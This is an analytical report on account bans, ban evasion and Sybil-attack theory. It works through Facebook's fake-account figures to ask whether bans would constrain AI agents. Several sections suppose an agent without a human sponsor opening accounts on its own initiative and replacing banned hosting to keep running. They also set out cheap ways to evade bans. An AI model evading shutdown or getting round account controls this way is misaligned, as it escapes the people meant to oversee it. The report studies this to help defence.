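# Fake-account removals and ban evasion as evidence on whether account bans would constrain AI agents

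## What account bans are, and why AI agents need accounts

An account ban is a decision by an online service to close a user's account because the user broke its rules. Bans are one form of account-level enforcement, which means refusing, limiting, suspending or banning accounts in response to misuse, rather than removing single posts or blocking single requests. Social networks, email providers, payment firms, cloud hosts and companies that sell access to AI models all do this. An article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*, gives an idea of the scale. VAB, a trade body, took the figure from data published by Facebook's owner, Meta.

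Account bans now have to deal with AI agents as well as people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, work through multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, "with little to no human oversight". Much of what an agent can do on the web, it does through an account. If an agent does harm, its account can be closed, but how much that helps depends largely on how hard it is to get another one.

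### From registration to return

A fake account is one that misstates who or what runs it, but companies define the term differently. The definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes accounts created to break the rules, as well as personal profiles for businesses or pets.

Enforcement starts before an account exists. *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019), written by Facebook's vice president of analytics at the time, describes the process. Facebook blocked some connections, including whole ranges of internet addresses, from reaching the sign-up form. It removed some accounts within minutes of registration, when the email address or the first actions looked suspicious. It removed the rest later, after their operators had behaved badly or other users had reported them.

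Sign-up checks range from trivial to demanding. In SMS verification, the service texts a code to a phone number and the applicant types it in, which shows little more than that the applicant can receive messages at that number. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is, as *aCAPTCHA* (2026) puts it, "easy for humans, hard for computers", so it becomes less useful as AI systems get better at such puzzles. KYC ("know your customer") is the banking term for checks that tie an account to a documented person or company. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on legal liability for AI agents, takes KYC as its model. Businesses would have to check the credentials of any agent they deal with. Those credentials would lead to a registered company and, if investigators required it, to the human behind it.

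AI companies have begun to make identity checks of this sort, but only for some of what they offer. Some checks apply to the API, the interface through which software, including an agent, sends requests to a model or another service. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records, an original government-issued identity document and a selfie, or both, before giving a customer access to certain products and models. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants who fail keep any access they already had, so failing a check is much less severe than a ban. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks "for a few use cases".

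The services would lose honest customers if they checked everyone strictly. For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, which the British communications regulator Ofcom commissioned, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had worked against advertising fraud inside online platforms. The interviewees said that platforms make buying advertisements as easy as they can, because each extra step also drives away legitimate advertisers. They added that platforms typically judge an account when it posts something, and seldom when someone creates it.

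So services rely a good deal on monitoring accounts for signs such as a login from a new country, a change of payment card or a sudden jump in spending. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a house move or a shared family account, and the practitioners Gurley and Allen interviewed insisted that one signal is never enough. Schultz gives the example of Facebook users in Brazil who had taken to social media quickly and sent so many friend requests that they looked like spammers. Facebook therefore waited to see how doubtful accounts were used, which gave bad accounts more time as well. An AI provider can also monitor the requests that users send to its models. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its usage policy, and for API customers it bases the warnings on the level of violating behaviour across the customer's whole account.

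A ban usually comes after milder measures, such as a reminder of the rules, a limit on posting, a freeze on payments, or a demand to verify again. Meta disables an account under its *Account Integrity* policy when violations continue despite repeated warnings and restrictions, or when a violation poses a severe safety risk.

Closing one account does little if the same person holds forty others. Services therefore also practise linking, which means identifying accounts that belong to one operator so that they can ban them together. Meta reserves the right to disable any account that has the same owner as a disabled one or was created to evade an earlier removal, and its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy extends this to whole networks that the same people control. The evidence for a link is that an account shares a device, network address, payment details or content with one already banned, or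 has a similar email address. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) points out that the moderators of a Reddit forum lack most of this evidence, and that two people in one place may share a network address.

Services sometimes ban people by mistake, so they offer appeals. At Anthropic, for example, a user appeals by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and the company's safeguards team can look into the case.

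Ban evasion is the illegitimate way to return after a ban, by opening or using another account. Niverthi and colleagues, who studied it on Wikipedia, describe a cycle in which moderators or software ban a "parent" account, its owner creates a "child" account and resumes, and the child is eventually banned too. They distinguish this from sockpuppetry, in which one person or group secretly runs several accounts (sockpuppets) at the same time. In practice the two overlap. IFTAS's *Sock Puppet*, a glossary entry from an organisation that supports moderators of decentralised social networks, lists ban evasion among the uses of sockpuppets, and someone who already has a spare account when the ban arrives doesn't need to register a new one. The cycle ends in a second ban because the researchers selected pairs in which Wikipedia had caught both accounts, so their data could not include evaders whom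 nobody recognised.

### The accounts an agent would need

A service often cannot tell whether a person or a program is using an account. A login proves control of the account, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes, and a program can use valid credentials just as a person can. An agent can therefore do a lot through its user's existing accounts.

Even an ordinary job may require an agent to open new accounts. Cloudflare (2026), a company that sells hosting and domain names, says that a coding agent needs an account with the host, a way to pay and an API token (a secret string that lets software act for the account) to put a finished program online. Since April 2026, agents have been able to get all three from Cloudflare without a human filling in a sign-up form. The account is still tied to a human user, however. The payments company Stripe vouches for the identity of a user who has signed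 in to it, the user must accept Cloudflare's terms, and the bill goes to the user's own payment method, up to a monthly limit. If the agent misuses the account, the two companies can trace it to a known customer.

An agent acting without a human sponsor would have nobody's name or card to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that experts disagree about how likely this is. Whatever the likelihood, one can ask what such an agent would have to sign up for in order to keep going:

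- An email address, because most other services send their confirmations there. Losing it can mean losing the way back into everything registered with it.
- Hosting or computing power, since the agent's program has to run on some machine. A host that closes the account stops whatever runs there.
- A means of payment. Servers cost money, and an agent that turns to a bank or a payment firm is likely to meet KYC checks.
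- An account at a code repository, a site where programmers store and share software. An agent could keep its own code and tools there. This is probably the account it could most easily do without.
- An account with a model provider, if the model that does the agent's reasoning runs on the provider's computers.

An agent doesn't need an account with the model's developer if it runs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer then can't cut the agent off by closing an account. But large models need powerful hardware, so the agent would depend more on its hosting and payment accounts, where a ban could still affect it.

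An agent also doesn't have to register every account it uses. Gurley and Allen describe fraudsters who take over the accounts of real people and businesses, which are harder for a platform to act against because they have a history and sometimes a verification badge. Checks at registration don't prevent these takeovers, because the rightful owner registered the account years ago.

### Who is behind the account

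Evidence about AI and fake accounts often mixes situations in which a ban does quite different things.

Suppose a person runs fake accounts on a social network, deciding what they are for and using a language model to write the posts and profiles. Fake accounts were a problem before AI, which only makes the writing less work. A ban removes only the accounts. The person still has the AI tool and decides whether to try again.

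The fraudulent accounts may instead be with the AI provider. A person opens accounts under false details, or uses other people's, and runs an agent through them, perhaps for a purpose that doesn't involve a social network. If the provider bans the accounts, the agent loses access to the model and stops until the person finds another account or another model.

Finally, an agent may open accounts on its own initiative, because an account would help with its task or help it keep running. Agents registered accounts in tests and incidents during 2026, but registration alone does not show initiative. An agent that signs up with Cloudflare because its user wants a website is doing what the user asked. When an agent acts on its own initiative, no person wanted the account, and it is hard to say in advance whether that makes a ban more or less effective. There may be no person to arrange a replacement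 when the hosting account closes, but a capable agent might arrange one itself, at any hour.

Most of the evidence concerns people. Niverthi and colleagues date ban evasion to the first online social networks, almost thirty years ago, while agents that can open accounts are new.

### What a ban can achieve

Nobody who runs a large service expects bans to keep out every bad account. Bans work if they reduce the number, lifetime or usefulness of such accounts enough to matter.

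Number and lifetime hang together by simple arithmetic. If an operator opens r accounts a day, and each lasts T days on average before its ban, then about

N = r × T

of them are working at any one time. Someone who opens ten a day and loses each after three days has thirty. The service can go on banning ten accounts a day for years without bringing the thirty down. To do that it has to find the accounts sooner or slow the registrations.

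How soon a ban must come to be effective depends on what the account is for. One practitioner told Gurley and Allen that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then to disappear, so a ban after an hour is too late to affect them. But it would stop an agent that must keep a server running, because that agent needs an account that lasts for weeks. A service can also make accounts less useful before it bans them by limiting what new users can send or spend.

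A ban can block an operator, delay it, raise its costs or leave traces, and it may do only one of these. Blocking leaves the operator with no working account. It requires a check that the same operator cannot pass twice, which is presumably why OpenAI limits each person to one verification. Delay is weaker, because the operator still gets a new account after losing hours or days to registration and to any limits the service puts on newcomers. That hurts an operation with a deadline but has little effect on one that can wait.

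A ban raises an operator's costs when it forces them to spend money and effort on a working replacement account. This expense is called the replacement cost. Gurley and Allen argue that fraud prevention should make fraud "not worth the effort" and does not have to make it impossible. They also report that bad actors keep trying different platforms to find the best opportunity. Some of the abuse that higher costs drive off one platform will therefore move to another, so a drop in fake accounts on the first does not prove that there are fewer overall.

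Traces are the records of registration, payment and use that remain after an account is gone. They help the service link the operator's next account to the last one, and they may lead investigators to a person or a rented server, even where the ban itself stopped nothing. An account that a platform removes within minutes has done little harm but has also revealed little about its operator. The operator also learns from a ban. Niverthi and colleagues note that an evader uses the new account knowing about the earlier ban and its consequences.

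## Theory: how cheap accounts weaken a ban

Most of the theory goes back to two papers published in 2001 and 2002, before the large social networks existed. One is about whether a system can tell that two accounts belong to different people, and the other is about what happens to a community when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and take a new one.

### One party posing as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the practice of gaining influence or resources in a system by posing as many separate participants. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share storage or processing without a central operator. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several computers so that the file survives if one of them fails. This protection fails if those computers are really one machine using several names.

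In Douceur's model, every participant can send messages that reach all the others within a limited time, and nobody can jam the channel or break the encryption. But participants see only each other's messages, so they deal with identities (lasting names, such as cryptographic keys) and never with the people or machines behind them. Honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones may present more. Douceur deliberately chose favorable conditions. If participants can't tell whether two identities belong to different participants in this model, they have even less chance on a real network.

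A participant who wants to know whether two identities are distinct can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on others to vouch for them. Douceur assumes there is no trusted authority and examines the other two methods.

A test of whether two identities belong to different parties has to require something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as fifty participants. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each, and there is no limit to how many identities it can collect.

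Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If the network accepts a newcomer once q members vouch for it, an attacker with q identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a weak attacker gains if the honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 100 honest members, five of whom must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker ends up with 20 identities.

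Douceur concludes that without an authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions he considers unrealistic for a large system. All participants would need nearly equal resources, they would have to test all identities at the same moment, and they would have to require more participants to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest participants.

The result doesn't apply directly to a social network or an AI provider, because each is a central authority that can refuse anyone an account. But it usually doesn't know who is applying, and many sign-up checks are resource tests in Douceur's sense. A CAPTCHA tests for a little human attention, and an SMS code tests for access to a phone number. Services run these checks one applicant at a time, and under that condition one party can pass any number of them, limited only by the money or effort each pass takes.

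A service can also rely on an outside authority, but its protection then depends on what that authority does. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on those addresses being allocated centrally. An unrelated proposal for an internet privacy feature would have undone much of that protection. Similarly, a service that counts phone numbers depends on how freely phone companies issue them.

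### What free names cost everyone else

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) assume that people can change names at will and ask how much cooperation is still possible.

The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every player in a large population meets a random partner, and both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but a player can drop her name at no cost, and then nobody can tell her from a real newcomer.

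If players couldn't change their names, they could easily sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who had just cheated. A cheater would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round, so cheating would be a bad choice for anyone likely to still be playing then.

When new names are free, a player who cheats can avoid punishment by returning under another name. The players could threaten to all stop cooperating after a single defection. That works among players who never make mistakes, but otherwise one mistyped key or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

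A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" is sturdier. Established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A name with a clean record is now worth more than a fresh one, so its owner has a reason to look after it. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round comes to

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under fixed names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, that is about 0.95, and each player loses roughly half a point over her whole time in the game. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. There has to be a gap in value between old names and new ones, or people will cheat and return, and the least wasteful way to create the gap is to let established players gain at the newcomers' expense.

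If a service treats new accounts exactly like old ones, the owner of a banned account can get around the ban just by registering again. Limits on what new users may send or spend are a form of dues, and they restrict honest newcomers too. Dues also work only on people who want to stay. Friedman and Resnick assume that a small, fixed fraction of players are malicious and that no convention deters them.

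An entry fee for each name could replace the dues, and newcomers could then be trusted from the start. But people differ in what they can afford. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a player expects to stay for ten rounds and can gain about 10 in total, and a fee weighs a hundred times less on wealthy players than on poor ones. Since one defection gains 1, the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy, and no poor player would pay that for something worth 10. They also mention a bond, which a player forfeits for misbehaving, but they prefer fees because a bond requires a central authority to judge the behaviour. A platform is already such an authority, so it could take deposits and keep those of the users it bans, although users it banned by mistake would lose theirs too.

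"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors giving people names they cannot replace. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one name per person for each "arena", such as a collection of support forums. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without seeing it, so it knows who has a name but not which one. People may still use ordinary names, but others will not cooperate with them if they do, so everyone takes a certified name. Cooperation is then as high as it would be if nobody could change names, and nobody has to pay a fee.

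A ban on a certified name is final within its arena, unless the banned person can use somebody else's identity to get another certified name. The scheme also again requires Douceur's trusted authority, because somebody has to know that two applicants are different people. Many later proposals for "proof of personhood" require one too. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) describes these proposals as binding identities to physically present persons.

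### A model of turnover

Most services don't fully apply either remedy, so banned operators can register again. A small extension of the earlier formula N = r × T gives the number of bad accounts at any time and what they cost the operator.

Suppose an operator attempts r registrations a day and a fraction p of them succeed. The accounts last L days on average before a ban (L takes the place of T). New accounts then arrive at a rate of rp a day. If every live account runs the same risk of a ban each day, the service bans N/L of them a day, and the number of live accounts changes at the rate

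dN/dt = rp − N/L

An operator who starts with no accounts gains them quickly at first. As N grows, so does the daily number of bans, until it equals the number of new accounts. From then on

N = rpL

To hold N accounts, the operator has to make N/(pL) attempts a day. If each attempt costs c, the bill is

cost per day = Nc/(pL)

The replacement cost is c/p, which includes the cost of the failed attempts behind each working account. The table shows what an operator would pay to hold 1,000 accounts. The prices and lifetimes are invented round numbers.

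| Cost of one working account | Mean lifetime | New accounts needed per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (c = $0.10, p = 0.5) | 1 day | 1,000 | $200 |
| $0.20 (c = $0.10, p = 0.5) | 30 days | 33 | about $6.70 |
| $50 | 30 days | 33 | about $1,670 |
| $50 | 1 day | 1,000 | $50,000 |

An account's price and lifetime affect the operator's bill equally. Raising the price from 20 cents to $50 multiplies the bill by 250, and so does cutting the lifetime from 30 days to just under three hours. But the two changes burden honest users differently, because a $50 check falls on every applicant, while a service that bans within three hours has to judge accounts on very little evidence and will misjudge more of them.

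A platform that bans 1,000 bad accounts a day could have 1,000 of them active at any time if each lasts a day, or 30,000 if each lasts a month.

Whether the operator continues depends on how much an account earns. An account that earns v dollars a day pays for itself when vL is greater than c/p. At 5 cents a day, a 20-cent account has to last four days to break even, and a $50 account has to last 1,000 days. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) describes an economic model with a similar threshold, in which an attack succeeds only if the ratio of the goal's value to the cost per identity exceeds a critical level.

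Without bans, even a high cost of creating an account becomes small over a long period of use. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* that a creation cost K, spread over T periods of use, comes to only K/T per period. They add that a limit on registrations caps how fast identities appear but not how many are active at once. Entry checks and bans therefore depend on each other, because a ban makes the operator incur the creation cost again and the entry check determines how large that cost is.

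A service could also charge recurring fees, so that operators keep paying even if they are never banned. According to *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks*, such fees deter Sybil attacks better than one-time tests. In the example above, a fee of 10 cents per account per day would raise the cost of holding 1,000 cheap 30-day accounts from $6.70 to $106.70 a day. An honest user with one account would pay $3 a month.

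In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues use computation in place of money. Every identity must complete a new calculation each period by the same deadline, and nobody can do the work in advance or share it between identities. This is Douceur's simultaneous test, repeated indefinitely. The calculations cost less than a cent per identity per month, but an attacker needs many processors running at once. They calculate that an attacker with 1,000 processor cores would hold 41% of the active identities against 10,000 honest devices. If each identity only had to send a signed message, one core would be enough to hold 89%.

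The cost c is easy to overestimate, because one purchase can serve several accounts. If a service accepts a phone number for five accounts, the cost per account is only a fifth of the number's price. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki and colleagues apply this to phone-verification prices from 2013–2014 and find that counting the full price of a number for every account overstates the operator's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. At the upper end of those prices, a limit of three accounts per number removes the saving, raising the operator's cost by about 60% at no cost to a person with one account.

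### What linking changes

Sharing a phone number saves the operator money, but, as Maleki and colleagues note, it can also help the service to link the accounts.

Suppose the service links a share s of the operator's accounts and bans them all at once. If the operator goes on registering at the old rate, the number t days later is

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − s × e^(−t/L))

where N₀ is the number before the sweep. After one mean lifetime, e^(−t/L) has fallen to 0.37, so the operator has regained about 63% of the lost ground. If a sweep takes 80% of 1,000 accounts, the operator has 200 left. One lifetime later there are about 706, and after three lifetimes 960.

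How long this takes in days depends on L. An operator whose accounts last one day rebuilds nearly its full stock in three days, because it was already opening 1,000 accounts a day. If accounts last 30 days and the operator opens 33 a day, the same recovery takes three months. A sweep therefore does the most damage to operators whose accounts had been lasting a long time.

Instead of waiting, the operator can try to replace the 800 accounts immediately. That costs $160 at 20 cents per working account, or $40,000 at $50 per account.

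Repeated sweeps permanently shorten the average account lifetime. Suppose accounts would otherwise last 30 days on average, and sweeps come at random, every ten days on average, with each catching 80% of live accounts. The mean lifetime drops to just under nine days, so 33 new accounts a day support about 290 live accounts instead of 1,000.

Linking can also lower p. If the service refuses new applications that share a device or payment card with the banned accounts, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the operator ends up with a tenth as many accounts or pays ten times as much for the same number. This lasts until the operator replaces the shared device or card. In the extreme case, accounts are tied to a name that the operator cannot replace, so p is zero after a ban and no new accounts offset the losses until none are left.

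### Where the model fails

Accounts do not all face the same risk of being banned. Suppose an operator opens 100 accounts a day, of which 90 last a tenth of a day and ten last 100 days. The mean lifetime is about ten days, and N = rpL correctly gives about 1,009 live accounts, but 1,000 of these are long-lived. The service can truthfully report that it bans 90% of the operator's accounts within hours, yet banning those accounts faster would barely reduce the number that are live. If a sweep removed every account, the operator would regain only about 11% of them after one mean lifetime, rather than 63%, because the long-lived accounts build up slowly.

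Operators can also register in bursts. Someone who needs 1,000 accounts for one afternoon pays $200 once, at the cheap price, and doesn't need them to survive the week. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) describes a system that requires each newcomer to spend computing or some other resource, and requires more when many others have just arrived. If one honest newcomer normally arrives each minute, 100 registrations in the same minute require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of the resource. Spread over 100 minutes, they would require one or two units each. Honest people who arrive during an attack must also spend more, but their total spending grows only with about the square root of the attacker's, so if the attacker spends a hundred times more, they spend roughly ten times more. Gupta and colleagues prove this for an attacker who controls at most one eighteenth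 of the system's resources. They say the design can tolerate larger shares, but a platform has no obvious way to verify what share an attacker controls.

A patient operator can avoid the surcharge by registering accounts slowly and leaving them idle. The practitioners told Gurley and Allen that platforms typically judge an account when it posts something, so idle accounts may last much longer than active ones. The model uses the same L for idle and active accounts.

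Accounts also differ in value. Suppose new accounts can do little in their first week, and the risk of a ban is as high in that week as later. An operator whose accounts last one day on average then has fewer than one fully usable account among 1,000, while one whose accounts last 30 days has about 790. On these assumptions, Friedman and Resnick's dues look very effective when combined with quick bans. However, an operator who behaves well until the limits are lifted may avoid being banned in the first week.

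If an AI agent needs only one account of a kind, such as a hosting account, the interruption from a ban matters more than the daily cost of replacements, which is small even at $50 an account. If accounts last L days and a replacement takes D days to arrange, the agent has a working account for a fraction L/(L + D) of the time. When a replacement takes one day, that fraction is 97% if accounts last 30 days and 50% if they last one day. A spare account would fill the gap, unless the company had linked the two accounts and closed both.

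## Platforms' counts of removed fake accounts

Meta reports two main figures on fake Facebook accounts. "Accounts actioned" is the number of fake accounts it disabled in a period, and prevalence is its estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake. In the turnover model, accounts actioned is a flow, while prevalence describes a stock. Account lifetime matters as much as either figure and has to be worked out from the two.

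### Facebook's totals since 2018

VAB, the advertising trade body, added up Meta's counts by year, and PPC Land (2026) printed the result.

| Year | Fake accounts actioned on Facebook (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.34 |
| 2019 | 6.50 |
| 2020 | 5.80 |
| 2021 | 6.50 |
| 2022 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 2.62 |
| 2024 | 4.33 |
| 2025 | 3.50 |

VAB's members compete with Meta for advertising money, so VAB has a reason to present the totals unfavorably, but the counts come from Meta.

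The counts also vary a lot within a year. In written evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, Meta (2026) put the recent high at 1.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the low at 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's EU *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report gives 692 million for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion for the fourth. If VAB's total for 2025 is right, that leaves about 1.0 billion for the first quarter. The count halved in the six months to the second quarter of 2025, then rose by almost 60% between the third and fourth quarters.

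The key findings of Meta's enforcement report for the first half of 2026 contain no count of fake accounts. They describe the prevalence of violating content as steady in most areas, apart from nudity and graphic violence. The Indonesian newspaper article *Meta Kerahkan AI untuk Berburu Penipu Digital* (2026) reports that Meta removed more than 120 million accounts, pages and groups for misusing somebody's identity between January and mid-May. That figure does not continue the series of fake-account counts, because it includes pages and groups and leaves out fake accounts that impersonate nobody.

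### Why the totals swing

*Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year* (Segarra, May 2019) reported the number of accounts that Facebook had removed in three months alongside its 2.38 billion monthly active users. Schultz explained at the time that Facebook removed most of the accounts within minutes of their creation, before they could count as active users. The two numbers therefore hardly overlap, and they don't imply that about nine in ten active users were fake.

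The total for that quarter had nearly doubled from 1.2 billion in the quarter before. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed automated attacks by people trying to create large numbers of accounts at once (Youn 2019, *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*). Schultz describes a spammer who quickly tries to create a million accounts from a single internet address. Facebook notices, removes them all and adds a million to its published count, although no user has come across any of them. He concedes that counting fake accounts "may be a bad way to look at things".

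The count also depends on when Facebook stops an attack. If it removes the spammer's accounts a minute after registration, the count goes up by a million, but if it blocks the connection before the spammer reaches the sign-up form, the count doesn't change. Facebook leaves out blocked attempts because it cannot know how many there would have been from a range of addresses it has blocked entirely. Schultz could say only that Facebook prevented "millions" of fake accounts every day this way. The published total would therefore fall if these early blocks improved, and also if spammers lost interest.

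A third possible reason for a fall in removals is that Meta has become more lenient. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes, and according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States had since fallen by more than 75%. Meta also let more users erase a first minor violation by taking a short course on the rules, which removed over two million strikes. Social Media Today noted less enforcement in several areas that year, along with fewer removals of fake accounts. But the new policy was mostly about what people may post, and it would not explain why removals of fake accounts rose again to 1.1 billion at the end of the year.

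Any of these explanations may apply to the largest change in the series, the drop from 5.80 billion in 2022 to 2.62 billion in 2023. The yearly totals alone are not evidence that Facebook's bans became more or less effective.

### The share of accounts that are fake

Schultz recommends prevalence as the better measure because it covers accounts that are in use. In its European report, Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

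Meta used to measure prevalence as a percentage of monthly users. Schultz defined it that way in 2019, and Social Media Today quotes a figure of 3% of monthly active users for the first quarter of 2025. Meta must have switched to daily users between that quarter and the third, which makes the apparent rise from 3% to 5% within a year hard to interpret. An account used once a month belongs to the monthly total but appears in the daily total on only one day in thirty. If fake accounts are active on more or fewer days than real ones, the percentage changes with the base even though the accounts are the same. Only the 4% and 5% figures use the same base, and since Meta rounds to whole percentages, the true change between them could be anything from almost nothing to nearly two points.

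Prevalence is also an imperfect measure, because the 5% includes harmless accounts, such as pet profiles, that the company does not prioritize banning.

The estimate also depends on who or what judges which accounts are fake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the measured prevalence of nudity and graphic violence in posts rose largely because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was beginning to measure prevalence with AI tools and that its next reports would reflect this. If the change extends to fake accounts, the 2026 figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. Under any method, the estimate will miss fake accounts that convince the reviewer or tool judging them.

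Even so, the estimated prevalence of fake accounts has varied much less than the number removed. Facebook estimated that 5% of its monthly users were fake in early 2019, when it removed 2.19 billion fake accounts in a quarter. In late 2025, when it removed half as many, it estimated that 5% of its daily users were fake.

### What the proactive rate measures

Meta told the British committee that its automated systems had detected 99.9% of the 1.1 billion fake accounts it acted on in the fourth quarter of 2025 before any user reported them, and that this "proactive rate" had stayed above 99% across reporting periods. Because Meta defines the rate as a share of the accounts it acted on, it excludes fake accounts that nobody caught and does not measure the share of all fake accounts that Facebook catches.

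Suppose a platform has 1,000 fake accounts and removes 100 of them, 99 of which it found before anyone complained. Its proactive rate is 99%, but 900 fake accounts remain.

Mass registrations raise the proactive rate further, because users have no time to report accounts that Facebook removes within minutes. The remaining 0.1% of the 1.1 billion removed accounts is 1.1 million accounts that users reported first, a negligible share of all removals. But if only one removed account in 200 had lasted long enough for anybody to notice it, users would have been first to report a fifth of those 5.5 million accounts.

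The proactive rate also depends on how Meta handles user reports. If Meta wrongly rejects a user's report of a fake account, it takes no action on the account, so the account does not lower the rate. The Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in April 2026 that, according to PPC Land, alleges Meta ignored or incorrectly rejected the overwhelming majority of users' reports about scams. A high proactive rate is compatible with this allegation, though no court has tested the allegation yet and it concerns scams in general.

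### How long a fake account lasts

If the number of fake accounts in use, N, is roughly steady, as many leave each day as arrive, and the turnover model gives their mean lifetime as

T = N / (accounts removed per day)

The calculation for the first quarter of 2019 uses the 2.19 billion removals and 5% prevalence reported by Youn and the 2.38 billion monthly users reported by Segarra. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the removals and prevalence come from Meta's European report. Meta (2026) reported in its quarterly results that 3.60 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in June 2026. Fewer people than that must use Facebook each day, so using 3.60 billion as the base gives an upper limit.

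| | First quarter of 2019 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | 2.19 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Removed per day | 24 million | 12 million |
| Prevalence | 5% of monthly users | 5% of daily users |
| Users | 2.38 billion | below 3.60 billion |
| Fake accounts in use | 119 million | below 180 million |
| Mean lifetime | about 5 days | below 15 days |

These numbers are rough. A monthly base can include accounts that were active early in the month and gone by the end, which probably biases the 2019 estimate upward. Pet profiles add to the stock but are seldom removed, which makes the accounts that Facebook does ban look longer-lived than they are. Unused accounts have the opposite effect, because prevalence covers only active accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes about 575,000 accounts behind one operation, most of them dormant,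 whose owners were probably letting them age before use.

As in the turnover model, a few long-lived accounts can dominate the mean, so five or fifteen days is a poor guide to what any particular operator can expect. Suppose 95% of fake accounts last an hour and the other 5% last 200 days. The mean is

0.95 × (1/24) + 0.05 × 200 ≈ 10 days

although no account lasts anything like ten days. With 12 million registrations a day, 600,000 of them would be of the long-lived sort, and about 120 million such accounts would be in use at any time, next to fewer than half a million of the hour-long ones.

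The mean lifetime can also rise without any account lasting longer. If half of the spammers behind the hour-long accounts gave up, daily registrations in this example would fall from 12 million to 6.3 million, the stock would barely change, and the mean lifetime would rise from 10 days to 19. A change like this may explain why the limit for 2025 is higher than the estimate for 2019. It would also explain why prevalence changes so little when removals double or halve, since most removed accounts add almost nothing to the stock.

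To judge bans, it would help to know what share of registered accounts survive their first day and how long those accounts last. The published totals don't show either, because they count an account that Facebook removed after a minute the same way as one it removed after a year.

The counts do show that bans clearly keep the number of fake accounts far below what it could be. If Facebook had stopped banning fake accounts at the start of October 2025 and registrations had gone on as before, another 1.1 billion accounts would have survived until the new year, at least six times the number of fake accounts in use. That overstates the effect of the bans, because many of those registrations presumably replaced accounts that Facebook had just banned and would otherwise have been unnecessary. A very large number of fake accounts also remain in use, even though Facebook removes 12 million a day.

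### X, TikTok and LinkedIn

Surfshark's *Popular social media deletes 6.3B fake accounts* (2026) gives average yearly removals of about 4.5 billion accounts for Facebook, 1 billion for TikTok, 671 million for X and 112 million for LinkedIn. Surfshark sells internet privacy software, so it has some interest in alarming its readers. Its Facebook figure does agree with VAB's totals, which average 4.55 billion a year from 2021 to 2025.

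These figures do not show which platforms have the most fake accounts or fight them best, because a platform's single total does not separate registrations it refused from accounts it removed later. Facebook's count excludes refused registrations, and including them could completely change the comparison. Facebook says it refuses millions a day, which implies at least about 2 million a day, or 730 million a year, more than Surfshark's whole figure for X. If another company counts refused registrations, a strict sign-up check raises its total, whereas the same check lowers Facebook's.

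The companies' counts are also comparable only if they define fake accounts the same way. Facebook's definition includes harmless profiles made for a shop or a dog. A company that counts every account it suspends for spam will leave out those profiles and include some accounts whose owners gave their real names.

Averages over several years also hide the swings between years. Facebook removed fewer than 4.5 billion fake accounts in each of the last three years, and little more than half that number in 2023. Surfshark adds that Facebook removes one and a half times as many accounts a year as it has users, which again compares removals over a whole year with the number of users at one time.

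### Mistaken bans

A platform could remove more fake accounts by accepting more mistaken bans of real people, so a removal count means little without an error rate. Meta publishes a measure that seems to fit, called enforcement precision, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

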